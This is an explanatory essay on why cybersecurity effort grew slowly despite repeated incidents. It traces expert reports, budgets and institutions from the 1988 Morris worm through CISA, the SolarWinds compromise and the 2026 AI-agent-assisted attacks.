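# Why Cybersecurity Effort Grew Slowly Despite Repeated Major Incidents

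## The incidents, the institutions and the question they raise

Cybersecurity means protecting computers, networks and their data from people who want to misuse them. The National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002), a review by the US science academies of seven of their own earlier reports, describes three ways a system can fail: it can become unavailable or very slow, become corrupt and give wrong answers, or leak information to people who should not have it. *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a retrospective from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, notes that cybersecurity still lacks a commonly accepted definition.

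The first major attack across a whole network began on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) cites estimates that it affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 per cent of the internet at the time. Many more attacks have made the news since, and an industry worth billions of dollars now sells protection against them, but official assessments have remained gloomy. In 2002 the National Research Council reviewed eleven years of its reports and found that "not much has changed with respect to security as it is practiced". In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed, and called for urgent investment.

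The question is why a long run of well-publicised security failures did not lead companies and governments to do more, sooner, and whether that description is fair. *Cybersecurity effort* is the money, staff and research devoted to protecting computer systems. These need separate counts, since an agency can buy more software in the same year that it loses half its specialists. A *salient incident* is a security failure that receives wide attention from the press, officials or company boards. Salience is a poor guide to severity. The National Research Council observed that a plane crash leaves wreckage, whereas a computer attack may leave no publicly visible evidence, and organisations prefer to conceal the attacks they suffer.

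### Vulnerability, threat and risk

The Council's 2002 definitions distinguish between vulnerability, threat and risk, which ordinary speech tends to blur. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in the design, implementation or operation of a system. A *threat* is someone with both the motive and the ability to exploit a vulnerability. *Risk* is the likelihood that someone will exploit a vulnerability, or that a threat will become harmful. A computer that allows viruses to replicate has a vulnerability, and the person who writes the virus is the threat. Anyone who knows about the weakness and keeps running the computer while such people are active accepts some risk. Economists and insurers usually also multiply the likelihood by the size of the loss, so a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

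The Morris worm exploited vulnerabilities of all three kinds. One widely used program read incoming text without checking that it fitted the memory set aside for it, which was an implementation fault. Many vendors and administrators had left a debugging option switched on in the standard mail program, which was an operational fault. The Unix operating system was designed to keep scrambled passwords in a file any user could read, so the worm could test guesses against them.

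Risk can rise even when vulnerabilities stay the same. In autumn 2026 attackers began using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents built on language models to automate the stages of a break-in. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), states that the frameworks change neither the attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. They increase the speed and scale of attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of the NCSC made the same point about weaknesses "tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit in bulk. A level of effort that was tolerable one year can therefore become inadequate the next, even if no budget is cut.

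Defending against such attacks is part of *AI security*, which means protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting other systems from attackers who use AI. *AI safety* means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker intends.

### Who does the work

Four groups share the job of cybersecurity. Software vendors determine how many vulnerabilities a product ships with and whether its security features are on by default. The organisations that run the software configure it, install the vendors' corrections (patches), decide who may log in, and hire people to test their systems by trying to break in. Governments protect their own networks, pay for research, issue warnings and can make others liable for carelessness. Researchers look for vulnerabilities and work out fixes. In 1988, university groups at Berkeley, Purdue and MIT analysed the worm and found ways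 to stop it.

Because of this division of labour, one party's neglect often harms another. Attackers can take over thousands of poorly protected computers and use them to flood somebody else's website with bogus requests. A firm that secures its machines against such use pays the whole cost and, as the National Research Council pointed out, gets essentially none of the benefit, because the flood would have hit someone else. A cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision maker is an *externality*. In a *supply-chain compromise*, attackers exploit the same dependence by reaching their targets through a product or supplier the targets trust.

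The tasks fall into two kinds. *Preventive work* leaves systems with fewer vulnerabilities, while *response work* detects and contains attacks and repairs the damage. CISA's 2026 alert recommends both. The preventive steps are to patch promptly, take equipment off the open internet and give each account the fewest permissions it needs. The response steps are to collect activity logs in one protected place, watch for sudden bursts of traffic and rehearse a plan for an intrusion. Some work is both preventive and responsive. Berkeley's programmers released a preliminary patch for the mail program less than twelve hours after the worm's discovery, as an emergency measure that also permanently removed a vulnerability.

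Prevention is harder to justify than response. People can justify response work by pointing to an attack, but the benefits of prevention are events that do not happen. The Council compared money spent on prevention to insurance premiums, which look like waste in any year without a fire. Prevention also slows down daily work by adding extra checks. The Council concluded that people settle for the least security "they think they can get away with".

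### Ten incidents and what governments did next

The table lists ten prominent incidents, or pairs of incidents, and the main official step that followed each. The incidents did not necessarily cause the steps listed beside them.

| Date | Incident | Main official response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1988 | Morris worm disrupts the early internet | US Defense Department sets up an emergency response team, December 1988 |
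| May 2000 | ILOVEYOU spreads worldwide by email | The Philippines, where its author lived, makes hacking and spreading viruses a crime, June 2000 |
| January and August 2003 | Slammer and Blaster infect hundreds of thousands of machines | US Department of Homeland Security sets up US-CERT, a national response team, September 2003 |
| February 2005 | Data broker ChoicePoint reveals that fraudsters obtained personal records | Many US states follow California in requiring firms to disclose breaches, from 2005 |
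| Autumn 2008 | Malicious software enters classified US military networks | Defense Secretary orders the creation of US Cyber Command, June 2009 |
| June 2015 | US Office of Personnel Management reveals theft of federal staff records | White House orders a 30-day "sprint" to fix basic weaknesses, June 2015 |
| May and June 2017 | WannaCry and NotPetya disable hospitals, ports and factories | US and Britain publicly blame North Korea (December 2017) and Russia (February 2018) |
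| December 2020 | Discovery of the SolarWinds supply-chain compromise | Presidential order on the security of federal systems and software, May 2021 |
| May 2021 | Ransomware attack halts the Colonial fuel pipeline | First binding US cybersecurity rules for pipelines, May 2021 |
| Autumn 2026 | AI-agent attacks on governments and infrastructure | Alerts from the FBI, the NCSC and CISA, November and December 2026 |

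The United States founded CISA in November 2018, about two years before the security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds compromise in December 2020. CISA was one of the agencies that had to deal with the intrusion and could not have been created in response to it, though people regularly confuse the order.

The entries in the right-hand column also don't measure effort. A new agency may inherit its staff from an old one, and publicly accusing a foreign government takes almost no effort. Three of the ten steps created a standing organisation (the 1988 team, US-CERT and Cyber Command), and all three focused mainly on incident response or military operations. The 1988 team is now the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Its announcement by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (1988), mentioned the "identification and repair of security vulnerabilities",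 but most of the text was about reaching experts quickly in an emergency and putting them in touch with affected users and the authorities.

The 2026 row is the least settled. In a notice of 5 December, the FBI described campaigns running since at least October and asked organisations to let basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials, run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The notice names no victims. CISA has acknowledged "numerous incidents" at federal, state and local bodies, but its spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies had been breached (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Governments can issue warnings within weeks, but budgets and rules, if any follow, will take longer.

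### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Accounts of this history often treat three separate claims as one: that cybersecurity effort grew slowly, that it was too small, and that incidents did not increase it. Any one of them can be true while the others are false.

Testing the claim that cybersecurity effort grew slowly requires figures for money, staff and research over many years, based on consistent definitions. Those definitions may shift because the word "cybersecurity" has no agreed meaning. A company that moves its firewalls from the network budget to the security budget, for example, will record growth without having done anything new. The claim also needs a point of comparison, because spending can rise steeply and still lag behind society's dependence on computers or behind the attackers.

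Spafford's counts of malicious software give a rough sense of the size of the effect. In 1988, no more than about one new virus appeared each month. By 2003, vendors were receiving reports of more than ten new pieces of malicious software a day, roughly a 300-fold increase in fifteen years. Even a fast-growing security budget, rising by 36 per cent a year, would have increased only a hundredfold over that period, leaving a third as much money per new specimen. The count exaggerates the extra work, because most of those programs never spread far and one update to antivirus software can protect millions of machines. The value of the activity that stops when computers stop working would be a better measure, but it is much harder to determine.

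In 2002, the National Research Council complained that vulnerabilities in the United States were growing faster than the country's ability and willingness to respond. Effort could still have been growing rapidly. Two decades later, CERIAS wrote that the industry had grown to many billions of dollars but was "still failing to protect far too many of our systems".

Judging that effort was too small requires a standard as well as a number. *Underinvestment* is spending below the level that would minimise total losses, including those that fall on others. Whether a firm spends too little for its own good is a narrower question, and the answer can differ. According to the Council, private operators spend what they can justify on business grounds, which "may be much less than the nation needs as a whole". Such a firm is making no mistake by its own standard. The Council added that serious attacks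 are rare and the payoff from security is uncertain, and concluded that operators tend to underinvest. The losses that fall on others support that conclusion by society's standard. Uncertainty alone does not, because a firm that cannot tell what it is buying might just as easily buy too much.

The direct evidence would be an estimate of how much loss the next dollar of security would prevent, and for whom. A breach is not enough, even a preventable one, because the best affordable level of protection still lets some attacks through. The NCSC judged that good practice could have stopped "nearly everything" it had seen in the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). That is strong evidence that known remedies work and that many organisations had not applied them, but it does not show what applying them everywhere would have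 cost, or whether the organisations lacked money or good management. The Council found in 2002 that there were no widely accepted metrics for how much security an investment buys, and CERIAS reported the same lack in 2023.

Expert reports often use a different number, the *workforce gap*, which is an estimate of how many more security workers organisations need than they have. It is not a count of vacancies, because an organisation can need staff it has no budget to hire and no plans to advertise for. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as need.

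The claim that incidents failed to raise effort is causal, and it is the hardest to test. Testing it requires comparing what happened after an incident with what would have happened without it. A budget that stayed flat after a breach might otherwise have fallen, and one that rose might have risen anyway. Organisations that suffered an attack can be compared with similar ones that escaped it, if such organisations are available. The comparison has to run for years because, in the Council's experience, urging people to be careful may work only for a short time. It also has to measure prevention and response separately, because an incident could move staff from prevention to response without changing the total.

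Even the founding of CERT/CC, the clearest pairing in the table, has more than one cause. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) traces it to an agreement on 14 November 1988, twelve days after the worm. According to Spafford, a separate break-in on 29 November led officials to cut the link between two military networks and, coming so soon after the worm, prompted DARPA to act. The two accounts can both be true if the plan came first and the break-in sped it up.

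Incidents may also have a cumulative effect. CERIAS holds that the 1988 worm showed the need for a broader field of study, but that it took later worms and other malicious software to convince people, many of whom still doubted into the late 1990s that security was a proper subject. If so, a study of the whole series might find a large effect even though a study of any single incident would find little.

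## The record from the Morris worm to 2005: expert reports and official responses

Morris's worm was running on a machine at Cornell by 5 p.m. on 2 November 1988. It reached Stanford by 9 p.m. and about 1,000 computers by 4 a.m. the next day, according to a timeline in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). On each computer it read the files that listed other machines on the network, then tried to break into those.

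Two of the worm's methods used faults in standard programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords, trying first the account name, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the computer's own spelling dictionary. Spafford reports that some sites found this simple approach quickly broke more than half of their passwords. Many people used the same password on several machines, so a correct guess on one could give access to others. The worm also used "trusted hosts", a convenience that let users move between listed machines without typing a password.

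Most of the harm came from repeated infection. Morris had written the program so that two copies on one machine would detect each other and one would quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check, and the copies that did quit were slow to do so. Computers filled up with copies until they stopped doing useful work. The worm deleted no files, although experts told Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), that a few changes would have let it do so.

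Nobody was responsible for counting the machines the Morris worm infected, and estimates range from about 1,000 to 6,000. Press accounts gave the higher figure. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines at MIT. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

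The cost of the worm is also unclear. The same researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million, but two government laboratories alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, so his lower bound looks too low. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* cites court documents that give $200 to $53,000 per site, and even the top of that range is below what either laboratory reported. In 2003, Spafford wrote of a few thousand dollars in all. Anyone arguing in 1989 that the worm justified a particular security budget had no reliable loss figure to cite.

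The courts needed only a rough estimate of the worm's damage, because the legal threshold was low. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to enter certain computers without authorisation and cause losses of $1,000 or more by altering information or preventing authorised use. GAO doubted that prosecutors could easily apply the Act to a worm, since Congress had not defined "access" and a judge might not accept that slowing a machine down prevented its use. Morris argued that he had meant no damage and that the losses fell below the threshold. A federal court in Syracuse convicted him in January 1990 and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. Spafford thought the conviction deterred hardly anyone. By his count, fewer than a dozen people had been convicted of crimes involving malicious software by 2003, although tens of thousands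 of viruses and worms had appeared.

### Officials build a place to call

The most visible failure in November 1988 was in communication. A friend whom Morris had telephoned posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m., but the overloaded network delayed it by more than a day. Berkeley's first patch closed the hole in the mail program but left the other one open. People at Berkeley and MIT knew this about twelve hours before staff at Purdue worked it out independently and told everyone else. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting instructions and had no Unix expert on site to choose between them. Many sites disconnected from the internet as a precaution, which also cut them off from the fixes.

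Officials set about fixing that at a meeting on 8 November, hosted by the National Security Agency's computer security centre. Their recommendations began with a national coordination centre, an emergency telephone broadcast system and a response team. They also wanted the government to stay on good terms with the "old boy network" of academics who had beaten the worm. A Department of Defense team met six days later and sorted the improvements it wanted into two groups, "response organization and improved awareness". The team did ask for some preventive work: a survey of weaknesses in major networks, better passwords and more research. But its memo has only one sentence on research, while it lists about a dozen features for the coordination centre, including round-the-clock staffing and a single contact for the press.

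The memo also helps to date the origin of CERT/CC. Officials cleared the memo by telephone on 18 November, and it mentions a prototype centre that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute was already starting for DARPA. That fits GAO's date of mid-November, so the break-in of 29 November probably did not prompt the project.

According to GAO, the new centre had five staff, more than 100 specialists on call and no authority over anyone. Its officials expected to rely on DARPA's money until users recognised the centre's value and other funding was in place, probably within three to five years. The centre could tell people about a vulnerability, but it could not make a vendor repair it or a site install the repair. GAO's interviews suggested that vendors' failure to repair vulnerabilities and sites' failure to install repairs were both serious problems. More than a month after the worm,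 several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two holes it had used. Vendors often saved corrections for the next release, which could take six to nine months. Officials at one large company said that each fix required about twelve patches for its various machines, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

Late in 1988, intruders broke into computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the research company Mitre through a security hole that Berkeley had sent out a patch for in October. Livermore was still waiting for another vendor's version of the patch. Mitre had patched many of its machines, but not the one the intruders found.

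To increase coordination, GAO recommended that the President's science adviser set up an interagency group to direct security policy across the internet. The adviser's office did not intend to do so, and GAO lists the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented".

Some software did improve. Later versions of Unix moved the scrambled passwords into a file that ordinary users could not read, removing a weakness in the original design. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reports that Jack Brock, who directed GAO's study, told a House hearing that security had been strengthened since the attack. But these improvements fixed particular faults one at a time. In 2003 Spafford found that more than a quarter of reported flaws still came from programs failing to check the length of their input, the fault the worm had exploited in the user look-up program. Each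 week, 20 to 30 serious new flaws were appearing in widely used software.

Brock appeared before Congress again in May 2000, after ILOVEYOU. His 1989 report was subtitled "Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management". Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, had almost the same subtitle, but with "Improved Alert and Coordination Capabilities" as the need. After eleven years of building response centres, response still needed improvement and the flaws remained.

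### What vendors told the National Research Council

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), the earliest of the seven reports that the Council reviewed in 2002, asked why the products themselves were so weak. Most of its evidence on this question is in the chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, for which the study committee interviewed several hardware and software vendors.

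The vendors complained that managers would pay little for security. Customers described protections they would like, but never said they would refuse to buy a product without them. A company that released a secure product before its rivals could charge extra for only a year or two before buyers came to expect the same protection as standard. One vendor sold essentially the same operating system to two kinds of customer and mentioned security only to those with shared networks. Multics, the first commercial operating system designed with security as a goal, had earned a high government rating in 1985, but by 1990 its owner was preparing to discontinue it.

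Official testing did not help much. The government rated products against criteria known as the Orange Book, but by 1990 it was completing only about five evaluations a year, and a rating often arrived after the vendor had replaced the product. The database company Sybase spent five years developing a secure system to meet the criteria. The Air Force was set to use the system for a full year before the government gave any official opinion on whether it met them.

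The committee collected 30 federal purchase requests from 1989, 10 from defence organisations and 20 from civilian agencies, to see what buyers asked for in writing.

| What the 30 requests specified | Number |
|---|---|
| No security requirements at all | 5 |
| Compliance with a government security standard | 13 |
| Controls on who can use what | 13 |
| Records of who did what (auditing) | 6 |
| Encryption | 4 |

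The categories overlap. Three of the five defence requests that cited a standard did not name an Orange Book level, so vendors had to guess what to build. The Air Force dropped a requirement from an order for personal computers because no product on sale met it, so the order gave vendors no reason to develop one that did.

This is suggestive evidence, but there isn't much of it. A vendor asked why its products are insecure has an obvious motive to blame the customers. The purchase requests are better evidence because buyers wrote them before anyone asked, but there are only 30, and the National Academies chapter does not explain how the committee chose them. The committee also acknowledged that market data were "limited and of questionable quality", so it relied on its members' experience in companies and consultancies.

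Commercial systems with no security features dominated the market in 1980, but by 1990 a significant number of products let owners control access to their files. Many specialists credited government demand for this change, including a rule known as "C2 by '92" that required agencies to buy a basic level of protection. In another example of government demand, the National Security Agency developed a secure telephone with competing vendors, which cut the price of a unit from over $10,000 to about $2,000. Vendors did supply security when a large buyer committed to buying it. The committee's complaint concerned the other buyers, who made up most of the market. Economists later built formal models of this kind of market failure.

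The 1991 report also concluded from the worm that even organisations that understand the threats "may not act to protect against them", in a passage that the National Research Council reprinted in 2002. People outside the security profession had almost never been through a computer attack and thought of security as abstract, but the worm had struck expert users at leading universities. If the report was right, publicity would not be enough, because ignorance was only part of the problem.

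### The proposed Information Security Foundation

The committee proposed a permanent organisation for preventive work, the Information Security Foundation. It would write a set of Generally Accepted System Security Principles, test commercial products against them during development, and publish the results. It would also do research, teach good practice, and keep a database of incidents and vulnerabilities. CERT/CC handled emergencies, while the foundation would pass reports of such problems back to vendors and then evaluate what the vendors produced.

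The National Research Council wanted this foundation to be outside government, with a charter from Congress and a board of vendors, users and officials. Its income would come mainly from subscriptions and evaluation fees, but federal money would help start it and support particular activities such as research. Existing agencies seemed unsuitable because the National Security Agency had just shrunk the centre that evaluated products, and the government's standards institute lacked money and staff. Federal pay scales also made it hard for agencies to keep good programmers, whom the foundation could hire at market rates.

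The committee modeled its principles on those of accounting. In the United States, a private board writes the rules for company accounts, which carry weight because the federal securities regulator accepts them as authoritative. That arrangement grew out of the stock market crash of 1929 and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The comparison is weaker here because computing had suffered no comparable disaster, and the committee itself wrote that the country had so far "been remarkably lucky". Computing also had no regulator to make anyone follow the principles, although the committee warned that industry might face one if it did nothing.

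Congress never chartered the foundation. The closest equivalent was a volunteer committee called the International Information Security Foundation, which drafted security principles during the 1990s but did not test products. Other parts of the foundation's job were still not being done a decade later. The National Research Council found in 2002 that there was "no effective reporting" of attacks, because victims wanted to avoid embarrassment. Spafford wrote the following year that no organisation was collecting reports of even a majority of incidents.

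### From critical infrastructure to "not much has changed"

In the late 1990s the argument shifted from computers to the services that depended on them. A presidential commission reported in 1997 on what it called critical infrastructure: telecommunications, electric power, oil and gas, banking, transport, water, government services and emergency services. President Clinton responded in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which set a five-year goal of being able to protect these systems from serious deliberate attack. The directive established a warning centre at the FBI and encouraged each industry to set up a centre for sharing information. These centres were again mainly ways to learn about attacks and tell others about them.

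The Council published another broad study, *Trust in Cyberspace*, in 1999. Its diagnosis had changed little since the 1991 study. The Council's 2002 review, which lists the earlier reports behind each finding, cites both studies for its central findings on growing vulnerabilities and low private spending.

According to the National Research Council, security practice had not changed much, even though public policy had developed and people perceived more risk than before. Security was "far worse than what known best practices can provide", and organisations could have improved it greatly without inventing anything. This suggests that the incidents and reports of the 1990s changed opinion, but that opinion was not what held practice back. The Council thought changes in incentives, such as making businesses liable for poor security or tying their insurance to it, could have a dramatic effect.

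This evidence is also limited, because one board of the Council was rereading its own reports and offered no survey of what organisations did in 1991 and 2001. "Not much has changed" was an expert judgement about practice. It cannot mean that effort had not grown, since by 2003, as Spafford noted, a young antivirus trade had become a huge international industry. The money was going into detecting and removing malicious programs, while the systems those programs attacked still had the old kinds of flaw.

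### The 2005 request for research money

The last major report of the period concerned research. In February 2005 a panel of executives, investors and academics told President George W. Bush that federal support for long-term civilian work was shrinking just when the country needed it most. The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee's *Cyber Security* (2005) gives these figures for the 2004 budget year:

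| Agency | Cybersecurity research and related programmes | Long-term or academic part |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $40 million to $150 million | Very little, if any, long-term |
| National Science Foundation | $76 million, of which about $58 million for research projects | Mostly academic |
| National Security Agency | About $50 million | About 20 per cent long-term; $3 million academic |
| Department of Homeland Security | $18 million | About $1.5 million long-term |
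| Intelligence agencies' joint research office | About $17 million | One third academic |

The range for DARPA shows how poorly the government knew its own effort. The Committee described lengthy attempts to get exact numbers, but it could say only that long-term civilian research received between 10 and 25 per cent of federal spending on cybersecurity research.

The Committee attributed the shortage to two shifts. Military and intelligence agencies were classifying more of their work, so civilian vendors could not use the results and most university researchers could not take part. Agencies of all kinds were also favouring projects that would produce results within a few years. DARPA had once paid for much of the open, long-term research but now relied on scientists supported by the National Science Foundation. The Committee believed private firms would not fill the gap because they could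 not keep the benefits of basic research to themselves.

The clearest evidence came from Cyber Trust, a programme that the National Science Foundation began in 2004. That year it received 390 proposals and funded 32 of them for $31 million, which was 8 per cent of the proposals and 6 per cent of the money requested. The success rate across the whole Foundation was about three times higher. Reviewers judged at least a quarter of the proposals worth supporting, so at least 65 good ones went unfunded. Most of the funded projects received much less than they had requested. The Committee concluded from this that the programme could make good use of four times its budget, and it recommended an extra $90 million a year.

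The Committee also estimated that American universities employed fewer than 250 active cybersecurity specialists, many without formal training in the field or much professional experience. Such a small group could cover only a few topics and teach a limited number of students. The Committee set a goal of at least doubling the civilian research community by the end of the decade.

The field had fewer than 250 academic specialists, yet the programme received 390 proposals in one year, so either specialists applied more than once or many applicants came from outside the field. Either way, people were willing to do the work, and funding limited it more than the number of researchers did. The 8 per cent is also only one year's result, and because the programme was new, it may have attracted projects that had been waiting for a sponsor.

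The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee and the Council disagreed about what to do first. The Council had stressed in 2002 that known methods would bring large gains if people used them. The Committee agreed that they would help, but argued that even if everyone used them perfectly, the patching would never end, because the internet's designers had assumed that its users could trust one another. Lasting improvement would require systems whose parts did not trust each other by default, and in 2005 nobody knew how to build them. The two positions are compatible, but they imply different kinds of underinvestment. In the Council's view, organisations were neglecting tools they already had, and extra research grants would do little about that.

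The report's call for research is perhaps unsurprising, since three of the ten members of the subcommittee behind it held university posts. One of them, Spafford, ran a security research centre, and the report quotes his testimony to Congress in support of its case. A fourth member was the chief technology officer of TruSecure, a security company that owned ICSA Labs, the source of some of the report's figures on the spread of viruses. The remaining six were mostly investors and business executives, who had less to gain from university grants.

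The count of proposals is probably right, because it is an administrative record that the National Science Foundation could have corrected. The judgement that a quarter of the proposals deserved funding is less certain, because peer reviewers assess the quality of a project and do not have to say what the government should give up to pay for it. The Committee did not have to say this either, and it asked that the $90 million be new money rather than come out of other computer science grants.

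Expert panels also have a more general bias. Governments usually convene them when something is already worrying people, and specialists seldom report that their subject gets enough attention. Their reports may not be independent of one another either, since the Council reviewed its own work and Spafford contributed both a retrospective and a committee report. Still, their agreement is strong evidence that well-known weaknesses persisted, especially since GAO's auditors, who had no research budget to protect, described many of the same ones in 1989. The panels offered informed opinion on whether society was spending too little, but did not estimate the losses that more spending would have prevented. They could say little about how fast effort had grown, because they had no consistent figures over time.

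The Committee could not follow up on its goal because its charter lapsed in June 2005, about three months after the report. Bush transferred its duties to another advisory council that September. It remains unclear whether the research community had doubled by 2010. A later count of security professors would not answer that question, because the goal applied to people doing long-term civilian research, a different group from the 250 academic specialists.

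## The record from 2006 to 2026: CISA, SolarWinds and the loss of staff

In 2005 a small part of the Department of Homeland Security, a department then only two years old, was responsible for protecting the US government's civilian networks. A reorganisation in 2007 moved that work into the new National Protection and Programs Directorate. The directorate later also ran the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings, and an office that handles fingerprints and other biometric records, so its total budget is a poor measure of cybersecurity effort.

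At first the directorate could advise other agencies but not give them orders. In December 2014 Congress passed a law that let the Department issue binding security directives to civilian agencies, and in December 2015 it passed another that added emergency directives for urgent threats. Between the two laws, the government disclosed one of the largest thefts of personal data in its history.

### The breach of federal personnel records

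In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, announced that intruders had copied the personnel files of about 4.2 million current and former employees. A month later it reported a second theft, of background-check records on 21.5 million people. Those records include the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, debts and past drug use. The intruders also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which the victims cannot change.

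The agency's inspector general had warned in November 2014 that 11 of its major systems were running without a valid security authorisation. The inspector general suggested that the director consider shutting them down, but the agency kept them running.

During the 30-day "sprint" that followed, the White House told agencies to patch serious vulnerabilities, cut the number of accounts with special privileges and make staff log in with a smart card as well as a password. President George W. Bush had ordered a common smart card for federal workers in 2004. The share of civilian agencies' users who had to log in with this kind of strong authentication rose from 42 per cent in the last quarterly figures before the sprint to 72 per cent by the end of July 2015.

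The agencies reported those figures themselves, under pressure to show progress. Even so, the figures rose 30 percentage points in a few months, after agencies had got less than halfway in eleven years, which is good evidence that an incident can speed up preventive work. Conditions were favourable, because agencies had already issued most of the cards and the White House could see which agencies were lagging.

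### What the 2018 act changed

Congress turned the directorate into CISA through the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, which President Trump signed on 16 November. CISA's notice of 19 November, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2018), says the act "elevates the mission" of the old directorate. In Ripon Advance's *McCaul’s bipartisan bill elevating nation’s cybersecurity mission becomes law*, the act's sponsor, Representative Michael McCaul, linked it to the growing frequency of major attacks, "from state sponsored hacking to brand name breaches".

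Most of the act concerns names and reporting lines. It renamed the directorate CISA and changed the title of its head from under secretary to director. The director still reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security and remains in the same federal pay band. The four most senior officials could stay on under their new titles. CISA received three divisions, for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. The biometrics office moved elsewhere in the Department, and the Secretary had to decide where to place the guards for federal buildings. These changes gave the agency a clearer purpose and a name outsiders could recognise, which may have helped it recruit and deal with companies.

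The act gave CISA no new powers. Under section 5, nothing in the act may be read as giving the Secretary new authority, including authority to regulate or enforce. CISA could help the owners of power stations or hospitals "upon request", as the directorate had done. Section 6, headed "Prohibition on additional funding", requires the Department to carry out the act with money already authorised. A congressional report quoted in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* gives the purpose as helping the agency to carry out "existing authorities" more effectively. FEDweek also writes that the law "expands" the directorate, although the act added neither powers nor funding.

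In money, staff and legal power, the act itself contributed almost nothing, and whatever growth CISA later enjoyed came from other decisions.

### How the SolarWinds attackers got in

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor and manage the devices on a network. Orion needs wide access to do this, so an intruder who controls it can reach much of the network. Many federal agencies used Orion. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit of the federal response, intruders entered SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

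The intruders spent the autumn of 2019 testing whether they could alter Orion without anyone noticing. In February 2020 they installed a small program on the server where SolarWinds turned its source code into a finished product. CrowdStrike, a security company SolarWinds hired to investigate, found that the program waited until the server began to assemble Orion, swapped one source file for a doctored copy, and put the original back afterwards. Engineers who inspected their stored code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its digital certificate, which customers' computers use to recognise genuine software.

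Customers began to download the update in late March 2020. After installation, the hidden code lay dormant for up to two weeks, checked for signs that a security researcher was studying it, and then contacted the attackers through what looked like routine address lookups. The attackers used those lookups to identify which organisation they had reached. They did nothing more to most victims, but for a small number they sent further tools, stole passwords and, in some cases, forged the credentials that gave access to email stored with Microsoft.

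SolarWinds told investors in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6 per cent of 18,000. Press accounts that speak of 18,000 victims are counting customers who installed the update, most of whom the attackers did not exploit. The proportion was low because of the attackers' restraint rather than anyone's defences, and a group that wanted to destroy data could have attacked all 18,000.

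FireEye, itself a victim, found the intrusion more than eight months after the update began circulating and almost two years after the attackers first got into SolarWinds. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's login, learned from the employee that the phone was not his, and traced the intruders back to Orion. CISA's intrusion detection system for civilian agencies, Einstein, mainly compared network traffic with the signs of known attacks, but these attackers had used new code and servers.

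On 13 December, the day FireEye published its findings, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. It used an emergency power that Congress had granted in December 2015, six months after the personnel breach. The 2018 act had only transferred that power to the renamed agency.

SolarWinds is an awkward example of neglected remedies. Customers who followed the standard advice to install updates promptly let the attackers in, so spending more on patching would not have helped them. Limiting what Orion could reach on the internet would have helped, as would better protection of the server at SolarWinds, which no customer could inspect. Most of the damage fell on those customers rather than on SolarWinds, which makes it an externality, but that doesn't establish how much more SolarWinds should have spent, or whether any realistic sum would have kept out a determined intelligence service.

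The law did little to shift the cost of the breach back to SolarWinds. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023, alleging that it had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the Commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

### The 2021 order and the growth of CISA

GAO identified two weaknesses in the government's response to SolarWinds and to a second campaign, in which attackers linked to China exploited Microsoft's Exchange email software. Agencies shared information slowly and with difficulty, and investigators lacked evidence because some agencies had kept much poorer records than others. SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* attributes some of the trouble to legal limits, which extra staff would not have removed. In January 2022, more than a year after the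 SolarWinds breach was discovered, House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* still cited "significant gaps" in the government's ability to respond.

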